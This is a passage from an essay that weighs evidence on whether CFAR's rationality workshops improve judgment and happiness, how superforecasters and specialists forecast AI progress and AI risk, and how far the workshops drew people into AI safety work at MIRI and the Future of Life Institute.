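Selecting good forecasters made a much bigger difference than training. After the first year, the project put the best 2% of its forecasters, 60 people known as superforecasters, in five elite teams. They pulled further ahead in the second year, when they should have done worse if their first-year results had just been luck. Mellers and colleagues can't fully separate their talent from the benefit of working together. Either way, an organisation that wants accurate forecasts should probably spend more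 effort on finding good forecasters and grouping them than on teaching average ones.

That is rather encouraging for CFAR, whose instructors say that much of their work is bringing the right people together. But the project chose its top forecasters by checking a year of their forecasts against what happened, and CFAR has no comparable record to choose people by.

### How different is a CFAR workshop?

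None of these experiments tested CFAR's teaching. Most of the courses they tested lasted 30 to 90 minutes, while a CFAR workshop includes about thirty hours of class. If longer training works better, as the results from the university course suggest, a workshop might improve judgment more than the short courses did. But the students on the university course had months in which to forget a rule, make the mistake again and be corrected, so thirty hours in one week may not improve judgment as much as thirty hours across a semester.

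The bigger difference is that the games and forecasting lessons used questions with right answers, so the trainers could tell people how they had done. Participants in CFAR's workshops mostly work on their own lives, and someone who uses goal factoring to decide whether to leave a job might never learn whether they chose well. Practice with feedback seems to be what makes debiasing work, so this is a reason to expect less from a workshop. But people care more about their own jobs than about a fictional racing team, and may remember better what they learn by working on them.

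The experiments therefore show that teaching can improve some kinds of judgment, which CFAR's sceptics sometimes doubt. Evidence on whether CFAR's own teaching does so has to come from outcomes among the people who attended, which CFAR has tried to measure.

### Superforecasters and specialists on AI risk

The best evidence on whether people would judge the danger from AI correctly if rationality training turned them into superforecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute held it between June and October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants made forecasts on their own and then discussed them in several stages. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for writing arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

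The specialists and superforecasters disagreed most sharply about AI. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, the median specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap, even though both groups had a financial incentive to persuade each other and to listen.

If humanity survives to 2100, that will be only very slight evidence that the superforecasters had a better estimate than the specialists. The superforecasters gave survival a probability of 99.62% and the specialists gave it 97%, a ratio of about 1.03.

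The failed discussions should trouble people who think that reasoning skills can resolve disagreements about AI. But the participants weren't using double crux, so the tournament doesn't test CFAR's method. The institute later organised an exercise much closer to that method, for 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at about 0.12%. They worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the longer-term danger.

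Neither group moved much towards the other. They did find some useful questions, but the institute estimated that answering one of the best would narrow the gap of twenty percentage points by only about one. The groups were much closer on the very long run, as both thought AI had a substantial chance of severely harming humanity within the next thousand years. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have been about how soon AI would become dangerously powerful.

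By Sabien's standard for double crux, the exercise achieved a little. But while one question might settle an argument about school uniforms, beliefs about AI risk seem to rest on many smaller beliefs about how fast the technology will improve, whether people will notice problems in time and how governments will react, and no single answer changes the overall view much.

### How their forecasts turned out

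The tournament also included questions with earlier deadlines, and by mid-2025 the institute could check 38 of them. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate overall, so neither expertise nor an excellent forecasting record gave one group a general advantage over the other.

Both the superforecasters and the specialists expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* names three tests on which language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, scored much higher than forecasters had expected: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects)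 and QuALITY (questions testing understanding of long passages). According to Longterm Wiki, the superforecasters gave the AI outcomes that did occur an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists gave them 24.6%.

The clearest forecasting error was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* says that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard in 2025, the year one did. That forecast scores 0.95 on the simple version of the Brier score, where 1 is the worst possible result.

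These figures are averages over only the events that happened, so they favour forecasters who expect a lot to happen. A forecaster who gave a 90% chance to every conceivable advance in AI would score very well on this measure, despite being badly wrong about the advances that never came. There were also few AI questions, and one surprise, such as language models improving faster than expected, could have made several forecasts wrong at once. The superforecasters may therefore have made a single large mistake rather than many separate ones.

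The forecasts also predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and far fewer of the forecasters had used a capable AI system then. By late 2026 AI systems had gone well beyond school competitions and were proving theorems that professional mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The 0.38% figure is therefore not a reliable guide to what good forecasters believe today. It is still useful as evidence of how people with excellent records reasoned about AI when it was still possible to be sceptical of rapid progress.

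The forecasters may have been relying on a habit that had served them well. In politics, things usually stay as they are for another few months, and one of the project's early training courses taught forecasters not to predict too much change. A forecaster who applies the same caution to a rapidly improving technology will keep being surprised. Someone using the outside view could avoid this mistake by comparing AI with other technologies that improved quickly, but choosing the right comparison is hard, and a 45-minute lesson on reference classes doesn't teach it. Knowing about AI probably helps, though even the specialists underestimated its progress.

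### Does clear thinking lead to alarm?

Most superforecasters in the tournament still thought that extinction from AI was very unlikely after spending months reading the arguments of worried specialists, with an incentive to get things right. They have better evidence of clear thinking than almost anyone, because other people have checked hundreds of their forecasts. Their response counts against the hope, held by some people who worry about AI, that anyone who learns to think clearly will come to share their concern.

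A worried specialist can reply that the superforecasters didn't know enough about AI, and that their poor forecasts of its progress prove it. This is a good reply, but it implies that teaching people to reason well won't be enough, because they also need to know about AI to see the danger. The specialist could also say that superforecasters lack some other part of rationality, such as a willingness to take strange arguments seriously. But then someone would have to measure that quality separately, rather than assume that people who are worried about AI have it.

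The results also don't support the opposite view, that everyone else should accept the best forecasters' low estimate because those forecasters have considered the matter. Their record was mostly in politics and economics, over periods of months, and their accuracy didn't carry over well to forecasts of AI progress over three years. There is even less reason to trust it for extinction over eight decades, since nobody has a record on such questions.

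The superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, but their low estimates of extinction risk could still be right. AI could become very capable very quickly and still be safe if people solve the technical problems or notice accidents early enough to learn from them. But anyone whose low estimate depended on slow progress should have raised it by now. The increase should be larger the more their confidence came from expecting slow progress rather than from expecting people to cope.

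This doesn't confirm the specialists' 3% either. They were less wrong than the superforecasters about how soon AI would succeed in a mathematics competition, but that is weak evidence that they can estimate the chance of extinction. They were also likely to be more worried from the start, because people who think AI might destroy humanity are more likely to specialise in that risk.

In the experiments, people improved when they practised on many questions and soon found out how they did, and they improved most on questions like the ones they practised on. This suggests that a course on thinking about AI could have students forecast what new systems will be able to do, how they will fail and how companies will respond. AI now changes fast enough to supply such questions every few months, so students would at least get feedback on the right subject. Only a separate experiment could show whether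 this made them better at judging dangers that no one has seen yet.

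## What changed for people who attended CFAR workshops?

People who attended CFAR workshops in 2014 and 2015 reported a year later that they were somewhat happier, more conscientious and more satisfied with their work. They weren't earning more or working longer hours, and CFAR couldn't tell whether they had become less biased. Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, and CFAR collected it.

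### A trial with 32 applicants

In summer 2012 CFAR randomly admitted 15 of 32 applicants to its first minicamps and kept the other 17 as a control group. It surveyed both groups beforehand and again about a year later. Everyone in both groups had applied, so differences between applicants and non-applicants didn't distort the comparison.

A year later, income, happiness and exercise had not visibly risen. One reader had admired CFAR for running a trial, but was disappointed that it seemed to report these results and then carry on as before. The reader asked whether any result would lead CFAR to shut down, or to admit that it was a worse use of donations than it had thought. CFAR replied that it had asked a few people many questions, expecting mostly negative results, to find out what to test properly later. That's a reasonable way to use a small trial, but the reader had a point about exercise,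 which is the sort of habit that trigger-action plans are supposed to help with.

The trial was too small for the negative results to mean much. With groups of 15 and 17, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation or more, a very large effect for a camp lasting a few days. A moderate gain in happiness would probably have gone undetected.

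The trial's positive results may be false or exaggerated. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015) reports significant increases in emotional stability and in general self-efficacy, the tendency to see problems as solvable and yourself as able to solve them. Dan Keys, who was CFAR's research associate, warns that a small sample and a long list of outcomes make false positives more likely. If a trial measured fifty outcomes of a workshop that had no effect, two or three would probably look significant at the usual 5% level. These two results passed a stricter 1% test, so they are less likely to be due to chance. But a small trial can detect only large differences, so it tends to exaggerate any real effect it finds.

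CFAR also tried to measure reasoning directly, which was probably the part of the trial most relevant to AI risk. Before the camps, it interviewed people about intellectual topics and scored how well they thought. The scores were unreliable and took a lot of work to produce, so CFAR didn't repeat the interviews after the camps.

### A year after the workshop

The 2015 study was bigger but had no control group. CFAR asked everyone who came to a four-day workshop between February 2014 and April 2015 to fill in a survey roughly a week beforehand, and 196 people did. Of these, 135 answered again an average of 361 days later. Their average age was about 27.

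Keys gives the size of each change as d, the difference between the average scores before and after the workshop, divided by the standard deviation of the scores before it. In the table, a positive d always means an improvement. For satisfaction with work or study, d was 0.36, so someone with an average score a year after the workshop would have ranked above about 64% of the group before it.

| Significant change | d | No significant change | d |
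|---|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Efficiency at work | 0.21 |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | Logic puzzle | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Satisfaction with social life | 0.11 |
| How often people find a useful technique | 0.34 | Belief that people can change themselves | 0.07 |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Income | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Useful conversations | 0.02 |
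| Happiness | 0.19 | Openness to experience | 0.01 |
| General self-efficacy | 0.16 | Hours worked | −0.10 |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Three other tests of bias | not given |

(Some results on the right are larger than some on the left because those measures were noisier. The efficiency question, for example, asked about a single day.)

Of the 24 measures Keys reports, 13 improved significantly, too many to put down to chance, which would produce about one. Emotional stability and self-efficacy are the most interesting, because they had also risen in the 2012 trial. That trial had a control group, which the later study lacked, but only the later study had enough people. For these two traits, each study therefore makes up for some of the other's weakness, though the gains are small.

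Participants said that they found a useful new technique every 59 days after the workshop, compared with every 98 days before it. They weren't hearing about more techniques than before, but they tried more of them, and more of the ones they tried worked. Satisfaction with romantic life also rose (d = 0.15), apparently because the share of people with a partner rose from 58% to 67%. Average satisfaction hardly changed among single people or among people with partners, so those whose relationship status stayed the same may have been no more satisfied than before.

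By the usual convention, effects with a d between 0.2 and 0.5, like these, are small. In *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter objected that if a four-day workshop made men taller by that much, it would add between 0.8 and 2 inches, and millions would join the waiting list. (The commenter took the standard deviation of men's height to be four inches. It's closer to three, but that doesn't affect the argument.) Someone else answered that the right comparison is with what other programmes achieve. That seems correct, provided the effects are measured in the same way. In *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, a participant in the Austin workshop compared the 0.36 for work satisfaction with the effect of antidepressants, which is about 0.3. But the figure for antidepressants is the improvement over a placebo, while the figure for CFAR is the whole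 improvement, whatever caused it. The participant agreed when a reader pointed this out.

### The tests of bias

Although CFAR aims to make people more rational, tests of bias were a small part of the study, and they mostly failed. Keys says the study did not focus on how well people form beliefs or what impact they have on the world.

The survey tested four kinds of error: being over- or underconfident, letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, answering differently when a question is reworded, and failing to consider each possible case in turn. CFAR gave each question to half of the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, to avoid the practice effects that complicate some of the psychologists' experiments. This left far fewer answers to compare.

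On the first three errors, the participants as a whole showed no significant bias before the workshop, so there was no measurable bias for it to reduce. They may have been unusually careful thinkers, or the questions may have been too crude.

The fourth test was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Jack is married and looking at her. Most people answer that you can't tell, because they aren't told whether Anne is married. Of the half of participants tested before the workshop, 34% got it right, compared with 43% of the half tested afterwards.

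A gain of nine percentage points could easily be due to chance with about sixty people in each group. The margin of error is around 17 points, so the true effect could be anything from a slight loss to a large gain. In the motor-racing experiment with business students, the detective game reduced wrong decisions by about 13 points. If CFAR's workshop had done equally well on this puzzle, the study would more likely than not have failed to detect the effect. The results are therefore not evidence for or against the claim that CFAR's training reduces bias.

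### Could something else explain the improvement?

Keys discusses four other explanations, and is unusually frank about them for someone evaluating their own employer.

People may have given answers that sounded good, because most questions were about broad tendencies and it was obvious which end of the scale was better. Keys replies that the same people answered before and after the workshop, so a general habit of flattering themselves should cancel out. They also had a motive to look good in the first survey, when they were about to meet the people running it.

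That reply doesn't work where the workshop itself changed people's idea of a good answer. CFAR teaches that you should plan for obstacles and treat your emotions as useful, so its alumni know they're supposed to say they do. Keys therefore puts less weight on those answers, which show the two largest effects in the table. CFAR was also surveying two friends of each participant, before the workshop and a year later, which would have been a much better check. In 2015 it had nearly finished collecting these surveys and promised to report the results, but it doesn't seem to have done so.

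Sixty-one people never answered the second survey. If none of them changed, every effect would shrink to 69% of its reported size, and the gain in work satisfaction would fall from 0.36 to 0.25. The effects could be smaller still, since people whose year went badly may have been the least willing to reply.

Keys checked in two ways whether missing replies had skewed the results. The first check used the order in which people replied, assuming that those who needed several reminders resemble those who never replied. The first tenth or so to reply improved much more than the rest, but after that, improvement hardly depended on how late someone answered. Extending this trend to the missing people lowered the overall effect only from 0.54 to 0.51. (These figures combine twelve measures on a different scale, so they aren't comparable with the table.) For the second check, CFAR kept contacting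 people from the last two workshops who hadn't replied, until 42 of the 48 participants had answered. The average effect for those workshops was 0.54, the same as for the whole study. This is fairly reassuring, although the extra reminders added only about five people, and those two workshops may simply have been better than the others.

People in their twenties might also have improved without the workshop. Keys cites other research showing that happiness, life satisfaction and emotional stability don't rise on average at that age. Conscientiousness does, but by only about 0.03 a year, compared with 0.24 in the study. People who book a rationality workshop may improve faster than average. But if they were improving steadily, those who answered the second survey after fifteen months should have gained more than those who answered after six, and they hadn't.

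This check can't rule out that attendees recovered quickly on their own. Most ruts end, so if people tend to sign up when they are in one, they would feel better six months later even without a workshop, and wouldn't improve further by fifteen months. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Feeling stuck was one of the things that improved most, which is what you'd expect if this were happening.

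Keys answers that many people sign up months ahead, which gives them time to recover before the first survey. Keys also asked CFAR's staff, without telling them why, whether participants tend to arrive at a low or a high point in their lives. Five replied, on a scale from −10 (low) to 10 (high). Their answers averaged 0.4 but ranged from −4 to 3, and all five stressed that they were guessing, so this is very weak evidence.

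A control group would have dealt with both problems, because people who wanted to come but couldn't would also have matured a little and come out of their ruts. Keys explains that random admission would have been expensive because it meant finding people who wanted to attend and then keeping them away for a year. A critic proposed a cheaper comparison with people who were interested but had a clash of dates. CFAR had considered surveying newsletter subscribers and rejected applicants but decided against it, which was probably the study's worst mistake. Such a group would have been imperfect, but if its members had become 0.2 standard deviations more conscientious over the same year, nobody would give the workshop much credit.

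Even a good control group couldn't show which part of the workshop helped, because Keys counts new friendships and changes in self-image as effects of the workshop, along with techniques learned in class. The Austin participant suggested comparing CFAR attendees with people at other rationalist gatherings, which would come closer to testing the effect of the teaching.

### Slow publication

CFAR was slow to publish its research. In 2014 its website still said it was breaking new ground with randomised trials of rationality training. A critic pointed out that it hadn't published any papers on them and advised people not to donate until it did. CFAR admitted that the page was out of date and that it shouldn't be making the claim. It said it would probably run another randomised trial in 2015, but the study it published that year had no control group. It doesn't seem to have run a second trial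 that randomised admissions.

When the 2015 study came out, someone who had been in the 2012 control group complained that CFAR had never properly reported the earlier data, which they said made the new results harder to trust. CFAR replied that it had thought the trial too small to be informative, but that it had been wrong not to write it up and would post the numbers soon. The complaint matters because an organisation that publishes only its encouraging studies will look effective even if it isn't. Another reader suggested announcing in advance what each study would measure and how. That would have helped with the 2015 study, because CFAR dropped seven survey questions and added one while it was running, and Keys doesn't report the answers to them.

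In 2016, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years, although it found CFAR's management and operations below the usual standard for its grantees. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* lists publishing metrics of impact as one of the milestones for renewing the grant. In *Metrics and Milestones*, CFAR committed to devising clear metrics within six months and publishing them within a year. It expected to reach about 80% of its milestones with the grant and about 15% without it.

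CFAR's 2017 impact report counted alumni whose careers seemed to have become more useful, and left out the personality scales. In response, *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* argued that people are better at describing themselves as they are now than at working out what a past workshop did for them, and that results from a homemade measure can't be compared with anyone else's. It suggested using standard personality scales and Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete visual patterns. A commenter replied that almost every attempt to raise that kind of intelligence by training has failed, so the test would probably show no improvement even if CFAR's teaching worked.

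Keys answered that CFAR was still collecting the standard measures and was analysing a couple of years of data, but saw them mainly as a sanity check on whether the workshop did anything. They were little help in improving it, because the results took months to arrive, were only loosely related to what CFAR cared about, and couldn't show whether a particular class had worked. They were also too noisy to compare one workshop with the next. If 17 of a workshop's 25 participants reply, the margin of error on the change in conscientiousness is about 0.3, which is larger than the effect in the 2015 study.

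These are good reasons for instructors not to redesign a class because of a personality test, but they don't justify withholding the pooled results from donors and future participants, who only want to know whether the workshop has any effect.

CFAR's evaluation of its workshops still compares well with those of many organisations that train people for AI safety work. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a review of 17 such programmes, found that none had published results for a comparison group, though all of them reject most applicants and could follow up those who narrowly missed out. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. CFAR gave its response rate in 2015 and had at least tried a randomised trial.

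### Since the workshops returned

There is little sign of data newer than the 2015 study. CFAR's website updates on its 2022 and 2025 workshops describe what the staff tried and learned, but include no measurements of participants. A one-year follow-up of the November 2025 participants could only just have finished, so it's too early to criticise CFAR for not publishing one. Someone deciding whether to attend a workshop in 2027 is still relying on the 2015 study, as the Austin participant did.

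That study may not describe the new workshops well. According to *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, the second half is now meant to help participants connect the techniques to one another, to their existing skills and to their everyday lives. It also includes unhurried time for nature walks and sitting around a fire. These changes might make the benefits last longer, or they might only make the workshop more pleasant.

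### How the results bear on AI risk

The results are most relevant to the hope that training will help people who already work on AI risk do better work. A researcher who becomes more conscientious, plans projects better and feels less stuck will probably get more done. But being more effective helps only if they are working on the right thing. An engineer who built a dangerous system more efficiently after a workshop would have scored just as well on Keys's survey.

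The hope that training will improve the decisions of people in charge of AI depends on improving their judgment, and the longitudinal study provides almost no evidence about judgment. It also didn't measure whether anyone took up AI safety work, and its sample of 135 people who chose to attend provides little evidence about the public. A commenter in *Is there some kind of metric tracking net positive impact*, asked about CFAR's effect on the world, pointed to the study and thought that the workshops had been good for attendees but had done somewhat poorly on CFAR's main goals. The commenter added that if the goal had been greater life satisfaction, online classes that helped many people a little would have made more sense than workshops meant to change a few people a lot.

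CFAR could have tested judgment more directly. A commenter on its 2013 fundraising appeal wanted randomised trials that measured life outcomes or the accuracy of people's predictions. CFAR could have asked attendees and rejected applicants the same fifty forecasting questions before a workshop and another fifty a year later, some of them about AI, and compared the two groups' Brier scores. Participants could not have improved their scores by giving the answers they thought CFAR wanted. The test would have needed more people than the 2012 trial to detect a gain as small as the one from the Good Judgment Project's training.

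## Did the workshops bring people into AI safety work?

CFAR's workshops almost certainly helped some people get into AI safety work, but they seem to have drawn in few who weren't already interested in the subject. More often, someone who already worried about AI decided sooner to work on it, or met a future employer. It's hard to tell how many of these people would have entered the field anyway. Most of the evidence is self-reported, and CFAR's staff decided how to count it.

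### Counting better careers

CFAR sent a survey to all its alumni in May 2016 and an updated version in June 2017. The survey asked whether their positive effect on the world had grown because of CFAR and, if so, what they were doing differently. Staff read the answers and judged whether each person's current path was high-impact, whether it was substantially better than their old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant role in the change. They credited anyone who met all three criteria with an "increase in expected impact".

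The impact could be in the future, as long as the person was taking concrete steps towards it. Donors usually had to have given effective charities at least $5,000 more than they would have given, on average, without CFAR. For example, someone who gave $10,000, but without CFAR would have had an even chance of giving the same amount or nothing, would just qualify, because $10,000 − 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000.

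CFAR had 894 alumni by June 2017, and its staff found an increase in expected impact for 159 of them, or 18%. About half of the alumni didn't answer the survey, so the count probably leaves out some successes. About a quarter of those who did gave too little information to judge, and the staff counted them as having no increase.

In other ways the count may be too high. CFAR's own staff decided whether an alumnus's career was valuable and whether CFAR deserved credit for it. They also had a reason to find many successes, because Open Philanthropy had made publishing figures on career changes a milestone for renewing its grant. And they counted only gains, so the total didn't fall if a workshop drew someone away from more useful work.

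### What the 159 were doing

Many of the 159 had ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. The table shows each person's main type of work.

| Main type of work | Alumni |
|---|---|
| Donating money | 32 |
| Preparing for a career in technical AI safety | 28 |
| Other careers inspired by effective altruism | 27 |
| Effective altruist and AI organisations | 19 |
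| Running local groups or events | 17 |
| Working at or with MIRI | 15 |
| Working with CFAR or related summer programmes | 13 |
| Other | 8 |

Few of these people had jobs in technical AI safety. The 28 who were still preparing for one had no record of relevant work. Some of the 34 at MIRI and the other organisations did not have such jobs either. The 15 in the MIRI group include people who had only collaborated with it. The other organisations ranged from GiveWell, which recommends charities, to DeepMind and OpenAI, where some critics would count a new job as a harm.

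Another 30 of the 159 worked with CFAR or its summer programmes, or ran groups and events. These people can be very useful if they bring in researchers, but if they mostly bring in more organisers, the movement grows without producing much more AI safety work.

### The programmes about AI

CFAR's staff also rated the size of each person's gain from 0.1 to 10. The ratings helped less than they had hoped, because they thought real differences in impact were larger than the scale allowed. It was hard to say whether an exceptional person deserved 10, 80 or 200, and the choice would have greatly changed the total.

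By these ratings, participants in AI-focused programmes gained about 3.3 times as much as participants in ordinary workshops. The three AI-focused programmes were a summer programme for prospective MIRI researchers, a workshop on AI safety strategy, and a workshop for machine-learning researchers. CFAR's *August Newsletter* describes the 2019 summer programme, at which 31 mathematicians, programmers and researchers spent 14 days attempting research, practising double crux, writing blog posts and hearing from visiting AI safety researchers.

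The figure of 3.3 is the average of two estimates, because some people had attended several programmes and the staff couldn't easily tell which one had helped. One method credited every programme a person attended. If someone with a rating of 6 went to an ordinary workshop and later to the summer programme, it added 6 to the totals for both. This method gave AI-focused programmes an advantage of 3.7 times. The other method credited only the programme the person attended first, here the ordinary workshop, and gave an advantage of 2.9 times.

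Neither method deals with the main problem, which is that people who sign up for a programme on AI safety are already more likely to go into the field. The summer programme was also nearly five times as long as an ordinary workshop (three weeks in 2015), so it may not have achieved more per day. The true ratio could be higher than 3.3, though, if the AI-focused programmes produced most of the exceptional cases, because ratings were capped at 10.

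### Most of them already knew about AI risk

In July 2017 CFAR requested 20-minute interviews with 29 of its highest-impact alumni. It chose mainly people whose work was relevant to existential risk and whom it might plausibly have influenced. Two didn't respond or didn't want a profile, and CFAR left out another five because it didn't seem to have affected their paths much. It profiled the other 22, 12 of them for their work on AI safety (9 for technical work) and 10 for their work on the effective altruism community.

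All 12 of the people in AI safety knew about the subject before they came to CFAR. It was already a major focus for 8 of them, and some had done research with MIRI. CFAR had also recognised most of the 22 as especially promising when they first arrived.

This is evidence against the idea that people came to workshops to procrastinate less, heard about AI there and changed careers. It doesn't rule that out, because CFAR was looking for its most impressive alumni, and someone who first heard about AI risk in 2015 would have had little time to become impressive by 2017. Some of the 28 who were still preparing for a career may well have been drawn to AI safety by a workshop. Of the alumni who hadn't previously been involved with effective altruism or the rationality community, 14% had some increase in expected impact, compared with 32% of those who had been involved.

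The value of the workshops depends heavily on whether they persuaded people to work on AI safety, helped employers find promising people, or led people to start sooner. Persuading someone who would never otherwise have worked on AI safety could add a whole career. Getting someone to start a year sooner adds only a year, although an early year may be worth more than a late one if dangerous AI arrives soon. If the workshops mostly helped employers find promising people, a cheaper event might have worked as well.

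The interviews also contain some evidence that the teaching helped. Alumni said they had become more willing to consider unusual options, such as graduating early, or could now think about existential risk without feeling overwhelmed. Some regularly used a particular technique. Others had made friends at a workshop or found a job through someone they met there, benefits that didn't depend on the classes.

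Alumni who stayed involved were also more likely to show an increase in expected impact. Of those with an increase, 29% had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7% of other respondents. CFAR's staff warned against reading too much into this, since the people most excited about rationality and effective altruism may be more likely both to move and to do useful work.

### The founding of the Future of Life Institute

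CFAR (2017) published case studies of alumni whose work was relevant to existential risk. The most striking concerns the Future of Life Institute, a research and outreach organisation that five people founded in March 2014 to reduce existential risks, especially from AI. Four of the five had attended a CFAR workshop or one of the camps that preceded it.

One of the four, Victoria Krakovna, hadn't thought much about AI safety before she went to a camp in summer 2011. That autumn she moved to Boston for a PhD and got to know local rationalists she had met at the camp. Conversations with them helped convince her to take AI risk more seriously. In 2013 she and others in the Boston group moved into a shared house called Citadel, which they modelled on rationalist houses in California and New York.

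Three of the other founders, Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark and Meia Chita-Tegmark, attended a CFAR workshop in March 2013. They came across the Boston group that autumn, and Krakovna met Tallinn and Tegmark when they visited Citadel. The founders wanted to do more about existential risk. Meeting a houseful of people who cared about it gave them the idea of an organisation that relied heavily on volunteers. Krakovna coordinated the volunteers, many of whom worked from Citadel.

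In January 2015 the institute held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought leading AI researchers together with AI safety researchers. The conference led to a $10 million grant from Elon Musk for AI safety research, to which Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million. It also led to an open letter on research priorities that more than 8,000 people signed.

Tegmark wrote that "CFAR was instrumental in the birth of the Future of Life Institute". Jim Babcock, another of the Boston rationalists, guessed that without CFAR there would have been no Citadel in 2013, and that the local community would have been much less able to help. Krakovna guessed that without the rationality community the institute probably wouldn't have taken the form it did, and that the 2015 conference might not have happened. But she thought some of the founders would most likely have started another project on existential risk.

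Nobody can check that last guess, but the founders' history makes it believable. Tallinn, Tegmark and the fifth founder, Anthony Aguirre, had already worked together on a conference in 2011. So CFAR probably influenced the timing and form of the institute, and Krakovna's part in it, rather than the founders' concern about existential risk.

If CFAR deserved credit for even a tenth of the $11.2 million, that share would be larger than Open Philanthropy's first grant to CFAR. The tenth is only an illustration, and Musk might have given the money to AI safety by some other route. CFAR also chose this case because it had turned out so well, so it is weak evidence about the average workshop.

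### Hiring at MIRI

MIRI had six research fellows in January 2017, and CFAR described how it had influenced several of them. Benya Fallenstein was MIRI's first major research hire after it decided to concentrate on technical work. Fallenstein had already collaborated with MIRI and discussed a full-time job there, but leaving a PhD programme felt wrong for reasons that were hard to put into words. Shortly after a workshop in July 2013, Fallenstein talked through the decision with a CFAR staff member, partly using goal factoring. The drawbacks turned out to be fixable, and Fallenstein took the job.

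Fallenstein then asked about Nate Soares, who joined MIRI in 2014 and became its executive director the next year. Soares expected that getting involved would otherwise have taken at least a couple more years.

Scott Garrabrant had made progress on some of MIRI's problems as a graduate student before attending the 2015 summer programme. Afterwards Garrabrant finished a PhD in five months instead of a year and joined MIRI that December. Without CFAR, Garrabrant would most likely have joined half a year later, but might have taken an academic post instead.

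Jessica Taylor had planned to do machine-learning research at Google, and used a workshop in January 2015 to think hard about careers. Taylor put the chance of never joining MIRI without CFAR at 10% to 50%. Patrick LaVictoire thought CFAR had raised the chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%. By that estimate, about six out of ten people in LaVictoire's position would join with CFAR's help and three without it, so about half of those who joined would not have done so without CFAR.

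All of these people had some connection to MIRI or the rationality community before CFAR influenced their decisions, so they fit the pattern in the interviews. The classes also get some credit in their stories, since Fallenstein, Taylor and LaVictoire all mentioned goal factoring. Garrabrant gave more weight to being around people who made the job seem exciting.

Soares separately estimated that CFAR had made people already at MIRI more effective, and that these gains accounted for 5–10% of MIRI's research output. As an example, he said double crux had helped researchers collaborate. With six research fellows, 5–10% equals the work of 0.3 to 0.6 of a researcher. This is one of the few estimates of how much CFAR's training improved AI safety research, but it is a manager's impression, and nobody measured the output.

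Soares said that MIRI was so short of talent from 2013 to 2016 that it probably couldn't have replaced a researcher it lost. That makes each recruit more valuable to MIRI, but how much recruiting them reduced AI risk depends on the value of MIRI's research.

### Guessing what would have happened otherwise

In the 2017 interviews, CFAR asked people what "counterfactual you" would be doing if they had never come across CFAR. This was a clever question because someone who wants to be agreeable will tend to say that CFAR changed their life, but will also tend to say that their other self would be doing something valuable, which makes CFAR's effect look smaller. The interviewers also asked about other influences so that people wouldn't think only about CFAR.

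Staff wrote a profile of about two pages on each person, who checked it for accuracy. Staff then estimated what share of the person's gain in expected impact CFAR was responsible for, from 0% to 100%, and how large a donation an employer would accept in place of the person. They judged that 13 of the 22 had gained at least as much expected impact as an effective altruist organisation gets from a new hire. CFAR kept the profiles private because they contained personal details, so outsiders can't check these judgments.

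The guesses are unreliable even if everyone was honest. Forecasters in a tournament improve partly because they learn how their predictions turned out, but nobody finds out what they would have done without a workshop. LaVictoire added that he didn't expect to be well calibrated on such questions. CFAR (2019) later conceded that neither its staff nor its participants were very good at predicting what would have happened otherwise.

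Several organisations can also take credit for the same person. Peter McIntyre was a medical student in Australia, already very interested in effective altruism, when he attended a CFAR workshop in January 2015. There he met organisers of EA Global, a series of effective altruism conferences, and he later ran one in Melbourne. Conversations at that conference persuaded him to take time off from medical school, and contacts he made through the work led to a job at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. CFAR and EA Global could both say, perhaps truthfully, that he wouldn't have got there so soon without them, so adding their successes together would count him twice.

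Other events could sometimes have taken the place of a CFAR workshop. Stephanie Zolayvar, a Google engineer who left to look for work with more direct impact, thought something like EA Global might have had the same effect. As the movement grew, people had more of these alternatives, so a workshop in 2019 may have made less difference than a similar one in 2012.

### Researchers in 2019

By December 2019 CFAR had a more useful figure, because it started from people already doing AI safety work. It counted 66 technical researchers at MIRI, two university research centres, and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended a workshop of some sort, and CFAR thought workshops had played a "non-trivial causal role" in at least 15 of their careers.

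The figure of 38 is limited evidence, since researchers may attend a workshop after they have chosen the field. The 15 is better evidence, although CFAR again judged its own role. CFAR had between 894 and 1,900 alumni at the time, so 15 people would be 0.8% to 1.7% of them. That is close to the one in a hundred that would make a workshop look cheap, but the comparison holds only if a "non-trivial" role usually meant that the person would otherwise have done something else.

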